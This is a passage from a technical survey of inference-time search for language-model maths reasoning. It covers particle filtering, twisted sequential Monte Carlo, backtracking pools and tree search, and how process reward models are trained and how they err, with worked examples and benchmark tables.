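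Each draw adds some randomness, so some systems resample only when they need to. The particle method in *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) waits until the *effective sample size*, a measure of how many particles carry real weight, drops below a threshold. The usual formula is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the example shares of 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%, this gives about 3 out of 4, so a threshold of 2 would not trigger resampling. Until the next draw, each particle's weight is its previous weight multiplied by the new one. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives this rule for the case where the new factor comes from a PRM.

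### Sampling with a noisy verifier

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* that sampling partial solutions tolerates verifier errors better than keeping the highest-scoring ones. They treat a PRM score as the probability that a step is acceptable, and try to sample solutions in which every step is acceptable. Beam search in effect looks for the *mode*, the most probable solution according to the scores, and a small error can change which solution that is. Sampling explores the *typical set*, the range of solutions that together hold most of the probability, and a small error shifts that range only slightly.

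If the winning move in the table scored 0.59, beam search would still drop it, but at 0.61 it would get half the computation. With proportional sampling, the same change raises its share only from 26.9% to 27.6%.

Puri and colleagues used an algorithm that favors high-scoring prefixes even less strongly. It draws each prefix with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, a rule known as *softmax*. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring prefix is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scoring one.

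A verifier error has a small effect in one round, but the effect compounds if the verifier repeats it, because the algorithm applies the full prefix score every round without dividing by the previous one. In a large group, a dead end that scores 0.9 for ten rounds gains a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 150, over a sound prefix that scores 0.4 throughout. Errors that vary from step to step compound less because they partly cancel out.

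Sampling also depends on the size of the scores, while beam search depends only on their order. If a badly calibrated verifier output the square of each score in the table, beam search would make the same choices, but the winning move's share under proportional sampling would fall from 20% to 12%. The case for sampling is therefore strongest when the verifier often ranks prefixes wrongly but rarely gives extreme scores.

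Experiments on maths give mixed support for random selection. Puri and colleagues' particle filter was more accurate than DVTS, but the two methods also branch differently, so random selection may not explain the difference. Golowich and colleagues sharpened a PRM's scores in the MATH500 test where larger verifier errors often went with more correct answers. Sharpening gives high-scoring prefixes more of the copies. They suspect that it removes wrong prefixes more effectively but also loses some kinds of correct solution. That loss matters little when any correct answer will do.

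### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Particle filtering needs a rule for how many copies to make of a promising prefix. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) derives one for systems that finish with a weighted vote, which adds up the verifier scores of all solutions that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. When few of the sampled solutions are correct, these totals vary a lot from one run to the next.

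A *twist function* ψ sets the distribution that the particles should follow partway through:

$$\pi_t(y_{1:t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t}).$$

Each new weight is then $\psi_t/\psi_{t-1}$. If ψ is the value of the prefix, this is the ratio of values used above. Feng and colleagues showed that the square root of the value is a better choice of ψ, because it minimises the variance of the next weight when the generator proposes the steps.

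Suppose two equally common prefixes have values of 0.81 and 0.09, and the system wants to estimate the overall chance of success, which is 0.45. It sends a fraction $a$ of its samples to the better prefix and corrects for the uneven split by weighting the results. The variance of one weighted result is

$$\frac14\left(\frac{0.81}{a}+\frac{0.09}{1-a}\right)-0.45^2.$$

An even split gives a variance of 0.2475. Splitting 9 to 1, in proportion to the values, gives the same variance, because the rare successes from the weaker prefix then carry large weights. Splitting 3 to 1, in proportion to the square roots of the values, lowers the variance to 0.1575.

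Multiplying all the weights cancels the intermediate factors, as in step-by-step rejection sampling, so errors in the twists don't bias the weighted result as long as the final reward is exact. In the experiments, the final score was an estimate from the trained value model, so some bias could remain.

Feng and colleagues tested several twists on MATH500 with a generator based on Llemma-7B, a small maths model. Twists based on step correctness did not help. Like the correctness verifier that failed to guide search in the Game of 24, they do not account for how likely the generator is to finish the solution from a correct prefix. Value estimates made for a different generator worked better, but not as well as estimates made for the generator in use. The square root of the value worked better than the value itself.

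With a generator based on DeepSeek-7B and 240 solutions per problem, the full method solved 60.8% of MATH500, compared with 55.2% for the best weighted vote over independently written solutions. An unweighted majority vote solved 52.8% with independently written solutions and 55.6% with solutions from the particle method, so part of the gain came from better solutions rather than better weighting.

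### How many particles the theory requires

Golowich and colleagues bounded how far SMC's output can be from the target distribution that VGB also aims for. For H steps and N particles, the total variation distance is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}\,(1+C_{\chi^2})}{N}}.$$

$C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the true value. If a proof needs an idea that the generator finds once in twenty draws, and the rest of the proof is easy, this factor is 20. $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the verifier's average relative error. At each length, $1+C_{\chi^2}$ is at least the product of the averages of $\hat V/V^\star$ and $V^\star/\hat V$, which are the two averages in the weaker VGB theorem.

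For ten steps, with $C_{\text{act}}=2$ and both averages at 1.5, getting within a distance of 0.1 takes 45,000 particles. With a more typical 32 particles, the bound is above 1 and so provides no guarantee. A system can extend all 45,000 particles in parallel over ten rounds. The weaker VGB theorem requires far more rounds at the same error setting, but unlike this theorem, it doesn't require exact final rewards.

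SMC needs many particles for long solutions even if the verifier is perfect. Suppose the generator writes random bits and each 1 doubles the final reward, so two thirds of the bits should be ones. With one particle, resampling has no effect, and half the bits are ones. The share rises to 58.3% with two particles and 62.7% with four. It stays below two thirds because resampling can only choose among the existing particles, so when all four add a 0, it has to keep a 0. This bias adds up over the length $H$ of the string, and Golowich and colleagues proved that the number of particles has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt H$ to keep the total error small.

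Their remedy is to test each new step separately. The software picks a particle at random, extends it with the generator, and keeps the result with probability $\hat V(\text{new})/(\eta\,\hat V(\text{old}))$, where η is large enough to keep this at or below 1. It repeats this until it has kept N particles. In the bit example with η = 2, it keeps every 1 and half of the 0s, so a kept bit is 1 with probability exactly two thirds, even with a single particle. The number of draws needed per kept particle is about η divided by the average ratio of new to old scores.

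They also proved that if a particle method chooses each frontier without using later scores, no fixed number of particles is enough for every solution length. This holds even if all scores are within a constant factor of the truth. The required number grows very slowly, and their formula gives just over one particle for a million steps. The result matters mainly because it shows that such methods lack a way to use later evidence when judging an earlier prefix. Backtracking provides one. Golowich and colleagues showed that the prefixes VGB visits match, in a precise statistical sense, those of a particle method in which each particle has a random number of children.

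### Why one bad score can be final

Beam search and standard SMC build each new frontier only from the children they have just generated. Tran and colleagues call such methods *frontier-only*. Once these methods drop 13 − 9 = 4, they can't return to it, even if every continuation of the other moves gets a very low score.

A false alarm therefore does more damage in a frontier-only search, which discards the sound prefix, than in simple backtracking, where the generator can redraw the step from that prefix. If it was the only sound prefix in the frontier, the search can recover only if the generator corrects one of the bad prefixes in its later text.

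Using more particles reduces this risk, but extra copies of one prefix don't keep a different prefix from being dropped. Repeated resampling also leaves particles that descend from fewer and fewer distinct ancestors, which *Keep the Lineages Alive* describes as a classical problem.

### Keeping old prefixes in a pool

Tran and colleagues keep old prefixes in a *persistent pool* so that the search can return to them. In each round, the system selects M parents from the pool, generates N new prefixes from them, and adds these to the pool.

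If the system always selects the M highest scores, it can select only the previous parents and their new children, so keeping the unselected partial solutions in the pool isn't enough. In the Game of 24 example, with M = 2, the system first selects 4 + 9 = 13 and 9 + 13 = 22. Suppose their four children score 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15. The two parents are still in the pool with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, so the system selects them again. A new child can replace one of them only by scoring higher, so the second-highest score in the pool can never fall below 0.6, and the winning move, which scores 0.4, is never selected.

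*Subpool Selection* gets around this by ranking only a random part of the pool. The number of prefixes it draws is

$$K = \max\{M,\ \lfloor \rho\,|P| \rfloor\},$$

where |P| is the size of the pool and ρ is the average PRM score in it. The system then selects the M best of these K prefixes. Low scores overall make the subset smaller and the choice more random. In the example, the eight prefixes have an average score of 0.4, so K is 3. The winning move gets selected if it is in the subset and at most one of the three prefixes that outscore it is there too, which happens 32% of the time. The top-scoring dead end gets selected 37.5% of the time.

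The method is more likely to save a prefix with a middling score than one with a very low score. In a large pool with an average score of 0.6, if 20 prefixes outscore a given prefix in the subset, about 12 of them will also be in the subset. With M = 8, that prefix is unlikely to be selected. The K − M lowest-scoring prefixes in the pool can never be selected. A correct prefix with a score near zero will therefore be dropped unless the whole pool scores badly, which shrinks the subset.

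### Power Backtrack SMC

Tran and colleagues' other algorithm, *Power Backtrack SMC*, keeps old prefixes in the pool it samples from. In round t, it draws N parents from the pool by weight and generates one child from each. It also draws Nt prefixes from the same pool to keep as history. The children and the history form the next pool.

The weights aim at a distribution over prefixes of every length reached so far, in which each prefix z has probability proportional to

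$$p_{\text{LLM}}(z)\,r(z)^{\beta_t}.$$

Here $p_{\text{LLM}}(z)$ is the probability that the generator writes z, r is the PRM score, and the power $\beta_t$ controls how strongly high scores count.

A prefix can enter the pool as a new child or as a kept copy, and the weights have to allow for both routes. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight given to new children and pa(z) is the parent of z, the correction is

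$$F_t(z)=\frac{r(z)^{\beta_t}}{\alpha_t\,r(\mathrm{pa}(z))^{\beta_{t-1}}+(1-\alpha_t)\,r(z)^{\beta_{t-1}}}.$$

The denominator reflects how likely z was to arrive by either route. The formula leaves out the first term for one-step prefixes, which can't be new children, and the second for the longest prefixes, which can't be old. New children then get a weight of $\alpha_t F_t$, and kept copies get $(1-\alpha_t)F_t/t$ because there are t times as many kept copies as new children.

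In the first round, the search can backtrack by drawing a kept copy of a parent instead of its new child. With the power fixed at 1, the child's weight is its score divided by its parent's, as in ordinary SMC, and each kept copy of the parent has a weight of 1. If the child's score is half its parent's, the next draw is twice as likely to pick a given copy of the parent as the child. With a power of 9, it is 512 times as likely.

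In the experiments, the power rose by up to 9 per round, and by close to 9 when the scores in the pool were fairly even, so it can be near 90 after ten rounds. Suppose the generator is equally likely to write two prefixes. At a power of 90, if they score 0.9 and 0.8, the target makes the higher-scoring one about 40,000 times as likely as the other. If they score 0.99 and 0.98, it is only about 2.5 times as likely. Late in a search, the method therefore goes back mostly to old prefixes whose scores are nearly tied with the best. The target is by then much sharper than the softmax of Puri and colleagues, and it offers little protection against a large scoring error.

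Tran and colleagues proved that the weighted pool approaches its target as N approaches infinity. But they used N = 8, and the target depends on PRM scores rather than correctness, so the proof gives little evidence of how often the method finds right answers. A matched experiment gives better evidence. The version with old prefixes averaged 2.7 points higher on four benchmarks than a version with the same powers but no history, using almost the same number of tokens.

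### Tree search

In both of these algorithms, a prefix keeps its original PRM score however badly its children do. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) revises its estimates instead. It stores all explored prefixes in a tree, with a visit count and an average result for each. Starting from the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\bar v_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

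where $\bar v_i$ is the child's average result, $n_i$ is its number of visits, n is the parent's number of visits, and c sets how much to explore. When it reaches the edge of the explored tree, it adds a new step, gets a score from a verifier or a completed solution, and updates the averages all the way back to the root. With c = 1, a move that averages 0.6 over ten visits gets 1.09, while one that scored 0.4 on its only visit gets 1.95 and is next in line. An overrated dead end loses its lead as the bad results come in. The drawback is that the search needs many visits before the averages mean much, and each visit depends on the results of earlier ones, which makes it harder to run in parallel than beam search.

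### Memory and waiting time

Storing old prefixes as text takes little memory. A search that starts with eight prefixes and adds eight per round for 30 rounds stores 248 short texts. The *KV cache*, which holds the model's internal calculations for text it has already processed, takes far more memory. Tran and colleagues keep it only for the prefixes they are currently extending. When the search returns to an older prefix, the generator must process that text again before continuing. They measured a runtime overhead of roughly 10% relative to beam search and DVTS.

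Frontier-only particle methods avoid most of this reprocessing because copies of a prefix can share its cache. Puri and colleagues note that, with this sharing, generating N particles takes about as much computation as generating N complete answers. Scoring every particle with the verifier in every round adds more computation, and Puri and colleagues list the resulting delay as a limitation.

Resampling also can't start until the generator has finished the longest new step in the group, so one particle with a long calculation delays all the others. Feng and colleagues therefore skipped resampling for the first 50 tokens, allowed at most five resampling rounds per solution, and resampled the 240 particles in groups of 40. They also suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens. That would keep the particles synchronized, but the verifier would often have to score an unfinished step.

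## How step verifiers are trained and how they judge unfamiliar steps

Beam search, particle filters and persistent pools can limit the damage from a bad score, but they can't improve the score itself, which depends on the verifier's training. A PRM learns from a large collection of solutions in which every step is labeled, usually as "correct" or "wrong". The labels can come from people, from a stronger model, or from counting how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Systematic mistakes in the labels tend to reappear in the scores.

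### Where the labels come from

PRM800K's annotators marked each step 1, 0 or −1. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, treated both 1 and 0 as correct when they trained a PRM on this data. Human labels are expensive, especially for hard problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, employed 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to check olympiad-level proofs. A proof took 90 minutes to grade on average and another 63 minutes to review.

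A method called Math-Shepherd replaces the annotators with a *completing model*. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this model continues each prefix N times, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Developers can train on this fraction (a soft label) or convert it to "correct" or "wrong" (a hard label). Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team ran eight completions per step and counted a step as correct if at least one reached the known answer.

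They also had a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and judge every step. This third source of labels requires neither annotators nor completions, but a PRM trained on it will probably miss the kinds of error that the judge misses.

### Noise in the success counts

Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completing model reaches the right answer from there only 10% of the time. All eight completions then fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the method labels the correct step as wrong. Running more completions makes this error less common, but it also makes the method label more wrong steps as correct, because a completing model occasionally recovers from a wrong step.

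| Step being labelled | Chance that one completion succeeds | Labelled correct with 8 completions | Labelled correct with 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, hard problem | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Wrong step, rare recovery | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| Wrong step, frequent recovery | 30% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Zhang and colleagues tested stricter rules for labeling a step correct, using three million training examples. The PRM got worse as they required more successes, so they kept the rule that one success is enough.

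Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, ran between 32 and 128 completions per step, with more for harder problems, and found that some completions still succeeded after many of the wrong steps. They therefore labelled a step correct if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. For example, if the rate before a step was 10%, the rate after it had to be at least 8%. This rule raised their verifier's score on the ProcessBench test, described below, from 73.2 to 75.2. When they required the success rate not to fall at all, the score dropped to 72.3, probably because chance variation made many harmless steps look wrong.

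Soft labels are noisy too. A success rate $p$ estimated from N completions has variance $p(1-p)/N$, and *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimate from those completions alone can have lower variance. To reduce the variance, the paper also uses completions from the next step. A weighted average of the two success rates is still unbiased, because the value of a prefix is the average value of all its possible one-step extensions.

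Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and the next step changes that to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. With eight completions for each prefix, the best estimate of the first prefix's value is a weighted average of the two success rates, with a weight of 22% on the later one. This reduces the standard error from 0.177 to 0.156, about as much as if the first prefix had had ten completions. Sun and colleagues got a similar improvement in a simulation, and their method added 2.2 points to best-of-32 accuracy on MATH500. The method reduces the random error in a success rate, but not the error from using a success rate to judge whether a step is correct.

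### Labels made for a different model

A success count also depends on which model wrote the completions. Suppose a correct step leaves a long calculation that a strong model finishes 60% of the time and the generator finishes 5% of the time. With eight completions, the one-success rule labels the step correct 99.9% of the time if the strong model writes them and 34% of the time if the generator does.

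The better label depends on what should trigger backtracking. The strong model's completions better indicate whether the step contains an error, while the generator's own completions better indicate whether the generator should continue from there. Zheng and colleagues argue that completion-based labels inherently fail to indicate whether steps written by other models are correct. In the particle experiments of Feng and colleagues, however, value estimates made for another generator still helped.

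Human and judge labels avoid this dependence because they describe the step itself, which also means they can't show whether a particular generator is likely to finish the solution.

### What ProcessBench found about the labels

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level datasets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Three to five experts with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge looked for the first error in each solution until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts didn't agree, so the test leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

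A verifier has to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues used the test to compare PRMs trained on different labels. In the table, "located" is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identified the exact step with the error, and "passed" is the share of sound solutions in which it flagged no errors. The last two rows show the 7-billion-parameter PRM they released and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model they simply prompted to find the error.

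| Source of labels | GSM8K located | GSM8K passed | Omni-MATH located | Omni-MATH passed | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, public Math-Shepherd data | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
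| Completions and judge in agreement | 72.0% | 96.4% | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| None (o1-mini, prompted) | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

Completion counts gave the best result of the four single sources on grade-school problems but very poor results on olympiad problems. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's counts located 12% of first errors in Omni-MATH and wrongly flagged an error in 46% of the solutions that had none. Human labels worked much better on Omni-MATH, even though the human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, was the smallest and covers only problems from MATH.

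One reason is that models often reach right answers through wrong steps. Among solutions with a right final answer, the ProcessBench annotators found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A completion that reaches the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are correct. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a flawed step and a right answer, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located 1.2% of the errors, while the one trained on human labels located 28.2%.

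Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the completion counts and the judge place the first error at the same step. In a first trial, this removed about 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest matched one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. They trained their released PRM on a larger dataset filtered the same way, and it located 56.0% of the errors in those 259 solutions.

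Some PRMs also give their lowest score too late to be useful for backtracking. For four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs behave much like outcome reward models. Best-of-8 tests can hide this problem because they rank finished solutions. In those tests, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's completion counts averaged 65.9% and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%, although the PRM trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench.

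Researchers are still looking for step labels that are easier to produce. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by how it relates to the known answer, and reports better error detection on ProcessBench than with completion counts, which averaged an F1 of 27.7 in its tests. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model write a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, but rewards only the verdict on the whole solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains on the PRM800K solutions with their labels removed. Step labels still appear to help with finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat an ordinary supervised PRM trained in the same setup, but Qwen's PRM, which was trained on many more step labels, had the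 best overall score on ProcessBench.

### Harder problems

Every verifier in the table located fewer errors on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, and passed fewer sound solutions. Harder problems have longer solutions (sound ones average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 7.4 in Omni-MATH), which creates more chances for a false alarm, but this explains only part of the decline. If false alarms are independent across steps, the released PRM's pass rates imply that it wrongly rejects about 0.7% of correct steps in GSM8K and 2.5% in Omni-MATH.

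Pandit and colleagues built a test from 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps, and annotators marked 42% of the steps wrong. The results include the verifiers' misses and false alarms on individual steps.

| Verifier | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps rejected | First errors located | Sound solutions passed |
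|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 62.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 49.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0% | 12.9% | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.9% | 10.5% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 97.6% |

The 72-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 here. The weaker language models failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. One of them, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim after proving it for only one value.

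If 5% of fresh steps are wrong, the earlier formula for redrawing until a step passes shows that GPT-5's rates would leave about 1.2% of accepted steps wrong. The large PRM's rates would leave 4.4% wrong, so redrawing would help very little.

That estimate is somewhat unfair to the PRM. Pandit and colleagues marked every step that builds on an earlier error as wrong, even if its own logic was fine, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first error from their training data. The figures for locating the first error avoid this problem but are still low. The two benchmarks also differ in more than difficulty. Most of the new problems ask for proofs, stronger models wrote the solutions, and a step also counted as wrong if its justification was insufficient.

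Much newer models now exist, but even Fable 5 missed about a quarter of the flawed solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' physics test.

### Steps written by another generator

In *Hard2Verify*, a verifier's errors depended on which model wrote the step. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's rate of wrongly rejecting correct steps varied less between the models that wrote them. All three verifiers tested this way caught errors most reliably in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's.

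Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors when checking its own steps than when checking those of the other two models. The results also suggest that a verifier's miss rate measured on a weak generator will underestimate its miss rate on a strong one, whose remaining mistakes are harder to see.

Steps with errors deliberately inserted by a model are another unfamiliar kind. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain specified kinds of error, such as a contradiction or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

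On PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model (PRM), rejected 4.5% of correct steps and missed 79% of wrong ones. GPT-4o, prompted as a verifier, rejected 17% of correct steps and missed 42% of wrong ones, even though it had inserted the errors itself. PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors, and PRMs did no better than random guessing at detecting them. Some of these misses would do little harm during backtracking, because a redundant step rarely makes the answer wrong.

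Song and colleagues measured how well models detected errors at different positions in a solution. Two PRMs, ReasonEval-7B and one trained with Math-Shepherd labels, detected later errors better than earlier ones. This is a drawback for backtracking, because early errors waste the most work. The prompted proprietary models were about equally accurate at every position. Song and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a PRM's score on PRMBench and how well it chose among eight finished solutions.

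### Other subjects

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics, and there is less evidence about how they handle other subjects. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists MR-Ben, a test of error-finding in maths, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. The results described earlier suggest that transfer is weak. Tyen and colleagues' trained locator missed most mistakes in tasks it hadn't trained on, and the prompted models in Wang and colleagues' tests located far fewer errors in medical reasoning than in grade-school maths.

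Training a verifier on the task itself gives moderate accuracy. The PRM in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* judges steps in reasoning about how to expose a bug in a program. On steps with human-verified labels, it had 77.1% accuracy, 80.8% precision and 78.6% recall. If "positive" means a correct step, as the training setup suggests, it wrongly rejects about 21% of correct steps and accepts about 25% of wrong ones. At those rates, redrawing rejected steps would reduce the share of wrong steps from 5% to about 1.6%.

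In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a source of step labels that works in any subject. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Deng and colleagues treated a step as more reliable if the model assigned high probability to the experts it selected and if this probability varied little within the step. They computed these confidence values with Qwen3-30B-A3B and used them as labels to train an ordinary PRM.

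They then tested the PRM by backtracking. The software found the lowest-scoring step of a finished solution, and the generator rewrote everything from that step on. Across five other generators and six benchmarks in maths, code, general knowledge, logic and instruction-following, average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with the better of two PRMs trained on other labels. This is evidence that a PRM can help generators that didn't supply its labels. However, final accuracy doesn't show how many misses or false alarms the PRM produced, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on more subjects from the effect of the new labels.

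Deng and colleagues rescale the confidence values within each solution, so some step gets a low label even if the whole solution is right. A PRM trained on these labels can help locate where to restart, but its score is a poor basis for deciding whether to restart.

### Reasoning that retracts its own errors

A reasoning model may write a false statement, retract it a few lines later and continue correctly. A verifier should then accept the prefix again. If it keeps penalising the retracted error, it will wrongly flag every later step.

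Common training methods prepare PRMs poorly for this. Zhang and colleagues dropped all steps after the first error, so their PRM had no labelled examples of a solution recovering. Completion counts can hide errors when the completing model is good at correcting itself. If it recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, the one-success rule labels that step correct 94% of the time. That label is defensible as an estimate of the step's value, but a PRM trained on such labels can't reliably show where the error is.

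The main benchmarks don't measure this ability either. In ProcessBench, a model has to find only the earliest error, and Pandit and colleagues prompted their generators for exam-style proofs. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs they tested, missed 87% of the wrong steps in those proofs, but it was built for a different kind of text, long chains of reasoning. The closest evidence is the handful of physics solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found an error that the model had already fixed or had made in a detour it then abandoned.

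### Verifiers that write out their reasoning and run code

An ordinary PRM produces its score immediately. GenPRM, a verifier by Zhao and colleagues, first writes an analysis of the step and a short Python program to check it. The software runs the program and adds the output to the text. GenPRM then outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the step is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. They trained it on 23,000 examples based on problems from MATH, after discarding about half of the candidates because the completion labels did not match a model judge's assessments.

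The 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a PRM trained on the same data without the reasoning. Averaging eight separate verdicts on each step raised the 75.2 to 80.5. Most of the gain came from finding more wrong steps. With eight verdicts, a version trained to write only the analysis reached 78.8 and one trained to write only code reached 69.6, so the analysis mattered more than the code.

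Running a program can catch an arithmetic error such as 8 × 12 = 86, but it won't necessarily catch a misread problem, because GenPRM writes the program from its own reading of the problem. GenPRM scored below QwQ-32B, the model that wrote its training examples. QwQ-32B reached 83.7 on ProcessBench without any PRM training. Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM only on mathematics.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verifier may write more text than the generator. On problems from the AMC, another American competition, Zhao and colleagues found that with a small token budget, generating extra solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than checking with GenPRM. Checking became worthwhile at larger budgets.

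Averaging several verdicts may help less on harder material. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B, the score for judging steps hardly changed. Letting the same model reason for longer raised it from 59.7 to 70.9. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not those the verifier makes nearly every time.

### Uncertainty estimates and earlier steps

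A verifier that detected unfamiliar steps could trigger a slower check instead of rejecting them. Park and colleagues' quantile method is one way to estimate uncertainty about a step. Deng and colleagues offer another, which takes confidence values from calculations that a mixture-of-experts model already performs. These values predicted bad steps better than the model's output probabilities did in 13 of 18 comparisons. However, the reference scores came from other PRMs, so the test partly measures agreement with verifiers that also make mistakes.

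They also used the confidence values directly for backtracking, without training a PRM. On three small mixture-of-experts generators, this raised average accuracy by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single answer, and by 1.2 to 1.9 points over the best alternative they tried. But low confidence is different from error, since a model will give a high score to a step where it confidently misapplies a theorem and may give a low score to an unusual but correct idea.

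Verifiers can also accept correct arithmetic that rests on a false premise. Scoring each step in light of the earlier ones addresses this weakness. Zhang, Shan and colleagues multiply their verifier's step scores to get the probability that a solution is still sound. They train the verifier to make this probability high for successful solutions and to place the failure at the labelled step in unsuccessful ones.

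With Llama-3.1-8B and 128 solutions per problem, choosing by this score solved 50.6% of MATH500, compared with 47.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With Qwen2.5-3B, it solved 56.6% compared with 54.6%, but with only eight solutions per problem the ordinary PRM did better by 1.2 points. These results measure how well each method chooses among finished solutions, so they give only indirect evidence of how well it finds errors. The training data came from Math-Shepherd, so the position of the first error still depends on whether a completing model happened to succeed, and a better way of combining steps can't find an error that the labels marked as correct.

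## How repeated selection exploits verifier errors

A verifier's false acceptances do more damage when a system regenerates a step until one passes than when it scores each step once. Each new attempt may produce a correct step or a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and the system stops at whichever comes first.

### The ceiling on redrawing

Let e again be the chance that a fresh step is wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. By the earlier acceptance formula, the odds that an accepted step is right are

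$$\frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{em}=\frac{1-e}{e}\times\frac{1-f}{m}.$$

Redrawing therefore multiplies the generator's odds of a correct step, (1 − e)/e, by (1 − f)/m. The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula, because a step accepted on the hundredth try is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first.

Suppose the generator gets a hard step right 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong steps (m = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (f = 0.1), redrawing until it accepts a step multiplies these odds by 4.5, giving 1 to 2. The accepted step is then right only a third of the time, however many redraws the system allows.

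| Tries allowed | That many draws include a right step | System accepts a right step | System accepts a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 4 | 34% | 24% | 48% |
| 8 | 57% | 31% | 61% |
| 32 | 97% | 33% | 67% |

Thirty-two draws would almost certainly include a right step, but the system stops at a wrong one two times out of three. Removing every false alarm would raise the ceiling only from 33% to 36%, while halving the miss rate would raise it to 50%. For 90% of accepted steps to be right, the verifier could miss only about one wrong step in 90. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a similar asymmetry for best-of-N, where misses permanently cap the precision of the selected solutions and false alarms only slow selection.

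Scoring an accepted step again with the same verifier doesn't help if the verifier makes the same mistakes each time. A second verifier with the same error rates but independent errors would multiply the odds that the step is right by 4.5 again, and steps accepted by both would be right 69% of the time.

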